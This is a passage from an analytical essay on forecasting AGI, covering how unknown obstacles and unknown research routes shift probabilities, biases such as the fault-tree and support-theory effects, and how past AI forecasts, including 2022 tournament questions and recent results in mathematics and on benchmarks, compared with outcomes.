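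Wyeth found this plausible but not compelling, and asked why anyone should use the computation in one lifetime instead of the far larger amount in evolution. The other commenter gave some weight to both, though less to evolution because it is so inefficient. The choice matters a great deal because Davidson's upper limit of 10⁴¹ operations is about 17.5 powers of ten above the figure for a lifetime. If the price of computing falls by the same factor in each five-year period, a fixed budget will buy about 1.6 powers of ten more after ten years. Someone who spread their probability evenly over the whole gap would give only about a 9% chance that the amount needed falls within this increase. To reach 20%, they would have to favour amounts close to a lifetime's computation, as the commenter did, or expect budgets to grow.

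Cheaper computing is a reason to expect more attempts at a new method than in the past, so the age of neuroscience is weaker evidence than Wyeth suggests. But Moravec's forecast shows that people can have enough computing without knowing how to use it.

### Five obstacles and five routes

To see whether unknown obstacles and unknown routes to AGI would cancel, suppose that current methods face five unforeseen obstacles, and that researchers have an 80% chance of overcoming each one within ten years. If the obstacles are independent, the chance of overcoming all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Suppose there are also five independent unknown routes, each with a 5% chance of working within ten years. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

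The forecaster also needs a starting figure p, the chance that current methods would reach AGI within ten years if there were no unforeseen obstacles. If C is the chance of overcoming all the obstacles and R is the chance that at least one new route works, her total is

p × C + (1 − p × C) × R.

This assumes that the success of a new route doesn't depend on whether current methods succeed. The table also shows the results if the obstacles have a common cause, so that researchers overcome all of them or none, and if the routes likewise all work or all fail. In the middle column, each group has a 50% chance of having such a common cause.

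| | All independent | 50% chance of common causes | Common causes for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers overcome all five obstacles | 33% | 56% | 80% |
| At least one new route works | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| Total if p is 10% | 25% | 19% | 13% |
| Total if p is 30% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Total if p is 60% | 38% | 43% | 51% |
| Total if p is 90% | 45% | 58% | 73% |

If unknown obstacles and unknown routes are independent, they cancel only for a forecaster who starts with about a 30% probability of AGI by a given date. Someone who starts at 90% has a lot of probability to lose to obstacles and little room to gain from new routes, while the reverse is true for someone who starts at 10%. The same ignorance can therefore be a reason for a confident forecaster to expect AGI later and for a sceptic to expect it sooner.

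Researchers need to overcome all the obstacles but need only one route to work, so common causes raise their chance of success with the obstacles and lower it with the routes. This assumes that the 80% stays fixed, but Bagiński argued that the common source might be much harder to deal with than any single shortcoming. If researchers had only a 20% chance of dealing with it, their chance of overcoming all five obstacles would also be 20%, however easy each one looked.

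Obstacles and routes can also depend on each other. If p is 100%, the total is 48% if they are independent. But if new routes work only in worlds where AI is easy and researchers overcome the obstacles anyway, the routes add nothing and the total is 33%. If new routes work only when current methods fail, perhaps because researchers then turn to alternatives, the total is 55%. Demski expected less money for AI if superintelligence hadn't arrived by about 2030, which would make new routes less likely to work when they were needed.

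Demski's point about retrying matters more over a longer period. If researchers keep an 80% chance per decade of overcoming each remaining obstacle, their chance of having overcome all five rises from 33% after ten years to 82% after twenty. The chance that at least one new route has worked rises from 23% to 40%. Unknown obstacles are therefore a much stronger reason to doubt AGI within ten years than within twenty.

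### What would tip the balance

None of these calculations shows how many obstacles or routes there are. A forecaster who extends a past trend has already made some allowance for both, because the trend includes delays from unforeseen problems and gains from unforeseen methods. She should adjust her forecast only if she has a reason to expect more of one than before. Benson-Tilsen's claim that human writing is running out is a reason to expect more delays, while Demski's claim that AI will speed up research is a reason to expect fewer.

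Benson-Tilsen relied on language models' poor performance on novel tasks, and Demski agreed that their attempts at new proofs usually contained a basic error. Since 2025, AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, so neither can still use poor performance on novel tasks as a general premise. When a reader asked Benson-Tilsen about some early results of this kind, he said he had learned very little from them. He distinguishes between proving a new theorem and inventing a concept that mathematicians find interesting and start to use. The new proofs also don't test his prediction that, within the next few years, language models would probably not match their own performance with 300 times less training data.

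Wyeth had said that he would change his mind if AI could do realistic programming tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. According to Redwood Research, AI can now often do much larger ones if the results are easy to check. That meets his condition, but only for tasks of this kind. Benson-Tilsen had already expected AI to get better at carrying out practical tasks, and did not think this progress would show that AGI was close.

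Demski's claim about research has become much more plausible. METR estimated that AI had made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which is evidence that AI can speed up research before it matches people at everything. If that speed-up applied to all the work in the calculation above, the chance of overcoming all five obstacles within ten years would rise from 33% to 72%, and the chance that at least one new route works would rise from 23% to 35%. A forecaster who started at 90% would end at 77% instead of 45%. But METR estimated how fast a company is improving its current models, and Benson-Tilsen had said he was not talking about that kind of work. If AGI needs ideas that the companies aren't looking for, the chances may have changed very little.

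## How have forecasts of developments with no visible route turned out?

People tend to give too little probability to whatever a list leaves out. *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) showed this with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The diagram had six main branches, each with more specific causes beneath it, and a seventh labelled "all other problems". One group of volunteers estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch. A second group did the same with a version from which the researchers had removed three branches without telling them.

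| Branch | Full diagram | Three branches removed |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Starting system | 20% | – |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Ignition system | 14% | – |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5% | – |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

The missing branches had accounted for 39% of failures. The second group should have added this to "all other problems", for a total of 47%, but they gave that category only 14% and spread the rest over the branches they could see. When the researchers removed the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems instead, "all other problems" rose to 23%, but it should have been 61%. Experienced car mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

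A forecaster who lists three routes to AGI may also give too low a probability to "something else". She could check by giving one group of colleagues a list of six routes and another group only three of them. If both groups give "something else" about the same probability, they are paying little attention to what the list omits.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. They argued that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can bring different amounts of evidence to mind. If s(A) is the support that a person finds for description A, then

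judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Spelling out the parts of a possibility reminds people of evidence they would otherwise overlook, so they judge it more likely. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States had natural causes. Other students gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

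Donald Redelmeier and colleagues found the same effect among doctors in 1995. They described a patient with abdominal pain and offered two diagnoses and "none of the above". The doctors gave "none of the above" a probability of 50% on average. Other doctors, whose list included three more diagnoses, gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%.

Later experiments found exceptions. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues showed that spelling out unusual examples can lower an estimate. People gave death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" a lower probability than death from "disease". Illustrating "an unknown AI method" with programs that breed inside a quantum computer may therefore make readers think such a method is less likely. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that people who see a shortened fault tree may redefine the remaining branches, for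 example by counting a faulty ignition as a battery problem. This would make part of the shift in their estimates reasonable.

Spelling out the parts of a possibility can also make its total probability too high. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported that when specialists considered many detailed scenarios for Canada's future, their probabilities added up to well over 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2036 a 40% chance. She then lists eight routes, gives each 7%, and gets a total of 56%. She has learned nothing new, and her estimate has gone up because she spelled out only one side. If she also lists eight reasons why AGI might not arrive by then and gives each 11%, they add up to 88%. Scaling the two totals down so that they sum to 100% brings AGI back to 39%.

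### What forecasters expected in 2022

The tournament from which Narayanan and Kapoor took their extinction figures also included questions about nearer events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

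Four of the forecasting questions concerned AI tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares what each group expected with what happened. MATH has competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
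|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The four results probably had much the same cause, since better language models do better on every such test. If we therefore count them as a single surprise and use each group's average probability (24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters), it was about 2.5 times as probable on the experts' figures, and someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts with just over 70% confidence. If the four results were independent, the ratio would be about 65 and the confidence 98%.

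Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon removal. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

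Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much better than most individual ones, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Neither rule involves any argument, and the Forecasting Research Institute says they did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Their success is a good reason to start from a trend, but a rule that works for slow-moving quantities may fail badly when something speeds up.

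### Forecasts once a route was visible

FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of new mathematics problems that take experts hours or days to solve. In late 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of them, people predicted the score AI would reach by the end of 2025. OpenAI then announced that its model o3 had solved 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this already exceeded the median forecast at that point for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher figures. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the final median was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

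The same forecasters were roughly right about several other tests, though they underestimated AI performance on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. So forecasts of the next year were fairly accurate once o3 had shown that models could solve such problems, but earlier forecasts were much worse.

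Forecasters had more trouble with longer periods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares such forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened.

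| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

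Todd's forecast for the programming test was well above the panel's average but still far too low. One reason Todd gives is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster trend continued. The compromise was sensible at the time, so the error alone doesn't show that Todd reasoned badly.

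Todd also failed to allow for how test scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, since both double the share of problems solved. ARC-AGI-2, a test that François Chollet and colleagues introduced in 2025, is an extreme case. Each problem shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, and doubters could cite such scores as a sign that language models couldn't handle unfamiliar problems. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

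If the odds of solving a problem grew at a constant rate over those eighteen months, they doubled about every two months. The score would have gone from 3% to about 6% in the first two months, and a forecaster who extended that rise in a straight line would have predicted about 30% for November 2026. The 3% was good evidence of what o3 could do, but very weak evidence that later models would do as badly. Scores also rose quickly on the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-3. Leading models scored under 1% when it came out in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

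In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how much AI would affect society by 2040, repeating a question from nine months earlier. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average answer rose by 0.2 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, on a scale where 8 stands for a technology like electricity. By Carlsmith's reasoning, members who expect to raise their estimates again next year should raise them now, though a single rise doesn't show irrationality.

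Most of the experts surveyed still expected AGI to take decades. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected it around 2050. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every profession at nearly all non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

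### When a base rate stops applying

Famous open problems in mathematics have no worked-out route to a solution, but forecasters can still use a base rate. The 1 in 170 figure that Davidson considered comes from *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, in which Bergal took notable conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when they were proposed and resolved. The results fit a half-life of 117 years, so about half of such conjectures remain open after that time. Bergal warned that the list could be biased, for instance because people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if it was solved.

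At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 0.3 out of 100 open problems in six months. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record was four in a year, which is a rate of two in six months.

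The base rate accurately described mathematics as people had practised it. The number of problems solved in a year is the number of serious attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, and both had long been low. A mathematician could work for years on a single hard problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them in October 2026. These results used, on average, about three hours of the computing behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems it posed. Even a success rate of 6% produces hundreds of solutions when a model can attempt thousands of problems in a few hours each.

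Davidson's suggestion of counting research effort instead of years would have helped here, provided that the forecaster also foresaw that AI's attempts would begin to succeed. Someone who didn't foresee it could still have reacted quickly. Suppose that early in 2026 a forecaster expects people to solve four of the 100 problems a year, but allows a 1% chance that AI has made the rate ten times higher. If five problems then fall in one month, and the solutions are independent, this is about 5,000 times as likely at the higher rate, and the probability of the higher rate goes from 1% to 98%. A forecaster who had allowed only 0.01% would end at about 33%, and one who had allowed nothing would stay at zero however many problems fell. (If a company publishes all five solutions on one day, they are much weaker evidence than five separate successes, but they still favour the higher rate.)

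Some of the results surprised the people who knew the problems best. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function, which determine how the primes are spaced, have a real part of exactly 1/2. In October 2026 OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. Tim Santens said he had thought it was "complete science fiction", in the Proofs and Prompts collection *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the full hypothesis six weeks later.

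### Did anybody see it coming?

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Before 2026, people had solved only one of these Millennium Prize Problems. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem of this kind in about 2054.

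In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median expert's probability that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 as 60%. Aigazine reports a median of 20% for 2030. For 2040, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports 81% for the most confident quarter of the experts and 30% for the least confident quarter. Todd gave a 7% probability by the end of 2027.

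These forecasters did have an argument to consider. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind had said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might solve it within a year and a half. Panel members with high forecasts often cited this. Those with low forecasts usually didn't mention it or dismissed such statements by companies. One of them cited the president of the Clay institute, who had said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. A different company solved the problem about twenty months after the DeepMind statement.

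Todd had noticed that AI was improving quickly on FrontierMath, which was a reason to expect progress, but discounted it because Todd thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas. This objection seemed reasonable but turned out to be mostly wrong. Trusting it less might have prevented the mistake, but leaving more room for unknown methods wouldn't have.

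In May 2026, after AI had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, a mathematician writing in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) bet that progress was not about to level off. Finding a proof often takes a series of hints, and the mathematician thought AI would stay limited to proofs that need few hints only if, for some fundamental reason, it searched for them much less efficiently than people do. The results of the next six months supported this argument, which was specific about what AI would do next but didn't show how it would prove any particular theorem.

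### Forecasts that came too early

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Both parts of the forecast therefore took nearly forty years. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

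These forecasters could see a route, searching through possible moves or steps of reasoning, and early programs had made this work on small problems. But a chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking six moves ahead (three by each side) means considering nearly two billion sequences. In a 1973 report for the British government, the mathematician James Lighthill blamed this kind of rapid growth in possibilities for the field's disappointing results, and Britain cut the field's funding. Simon and Minsky had an argument for their dates, but they underestimated an obstacle that any larger problem would have revealed.

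Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. AI had become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for the result. Hinton was much further off about what hospitals would do with AI than about what it could do.

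Forecasts about self-driving cars have been wrong in both directions. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that computers could hardly take over, because nobody could write down the rules a driver follows. Six years later Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with little human help. Engineers had got around this difficulty partly by letting the software learn from data. Later forecasts were too optimistic. Ford said in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing services by 2021, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford later gave up, and Tesla had no robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began offering driverless rides to the public in Phoenix that year but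 took years to expand to a handful of other cities.

Levy and Murnane could see no route and were too pessimistic. The companies could see one but were too optimistic, and the work took much longer than they had promised. Driving safely on nearly all roads is much harder than driving well on most of them, and engineers had to find the rare dangerous situations one at a time. Those situations are a real example of Bagiński's unnamed shortcomings. The case also supports Demski's reply, because the engineers could keep trying.

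Company leaders have also been too optimistic more recently. Of the five well-known predictions that the AI Forecast Ledger has settled, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true on time. The misses include Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But Todd thinks these leaders were only slightly too early, since what they expected within six months usually arrived within six to eighteen months. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress overall than occurred, but it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

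### How much the record can show

Finding out how often developments with no visible route arrive would require a list of them drawn up before anyone knew the outcome, and most records aren't like that. The AI Forecast Ledger picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest. Survey organisers tend to pick tests that AI hasn't yet mastered but that developers are already working on, so a surprise is more likely to be an early success than a permanent failure. Almost nobody records the thousands of research ideas that people never expected to work and that didn't.

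Mathematics has better lists. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, also chose 49 open problems and classed them by importance. By autumn 2026 ten had fallen, five to AI alone and five to people working with AI. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Class | Posed | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

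A forecaster could fairly infer that AI-assisted research had solved about a fifth of such problems so far, but not that breakthroughs are easier than solid results, because one more or one fewer solution would change the breakthrough rate by 33 percentage points. Applying the rate to unknown AI methods would also be a mistake. A mathematical problem has a precise statement, and a computer can often check the answer, so an AI system can make thousands of cheap attempts. Finding a new way to build AI may require expensive experiments, and nobody knows in advance exactly what would count as success.

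Older figures for mathematics also need care. The website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. But people had solved some of these years earlier, and the site's contributors had only rediscovered the proofs (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Anyone who counted all 111 as new solutions would have overestimated the rate at which problems were being solved, and so underestimated how much AI later changed that rate.

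The wording of a question can decide whether a forecast was right. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a public forecasting question, has a median of December 2035. It requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the solution of Navier–Stokes in September 2026 didn't settle it at once. The question put to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel required only substantial help from AI, and by that wording a Millennium problem was solved more than three years before the end of 2030. Only 17 people had answered the Metaculus question, which is another reason to give its median little weight.

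Readers can misunderstand a question too. News reports and, at first, the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary said that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The actual question was what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. Someone who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it, and that most would choose something slower, would also have answered 23%. According to the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the report after the commenter titotal and others pointed this out.

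It's also hard to know whether forecasters who were wrong had missed an argument or heard it and rejected it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the 2022 tournament had an incentive to share their best arguments, yet few changed their minds. They evidently heard many arguments and weighed them differently, so showing them more would not necessarily have made them more accurate.

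There are also few independent cases. Nearly all the underestimates since 2022 come from one development, the rapid improvement of neural networks and especially of language models. Nearly all the overestimates from 1956 to 1973 come from a few researchers who had similar ideas about search. Even dozens of forecasts from each group would therefore be evidence about only two episodes. The recent episode is much better evidence about what current methods will do next than about whether a different method will replace them, because the surprising results mostly came from improving existing methods.

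Forecasts of AGI itself have hardly been tested. Respondents to an older survey, which asked for dates from 2012 onwards, typically gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by some year between 2020 and 2024, according to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Those years have passed, but an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Another small test will come in 2030, from a question in the 2022 tournament about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, and if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1.
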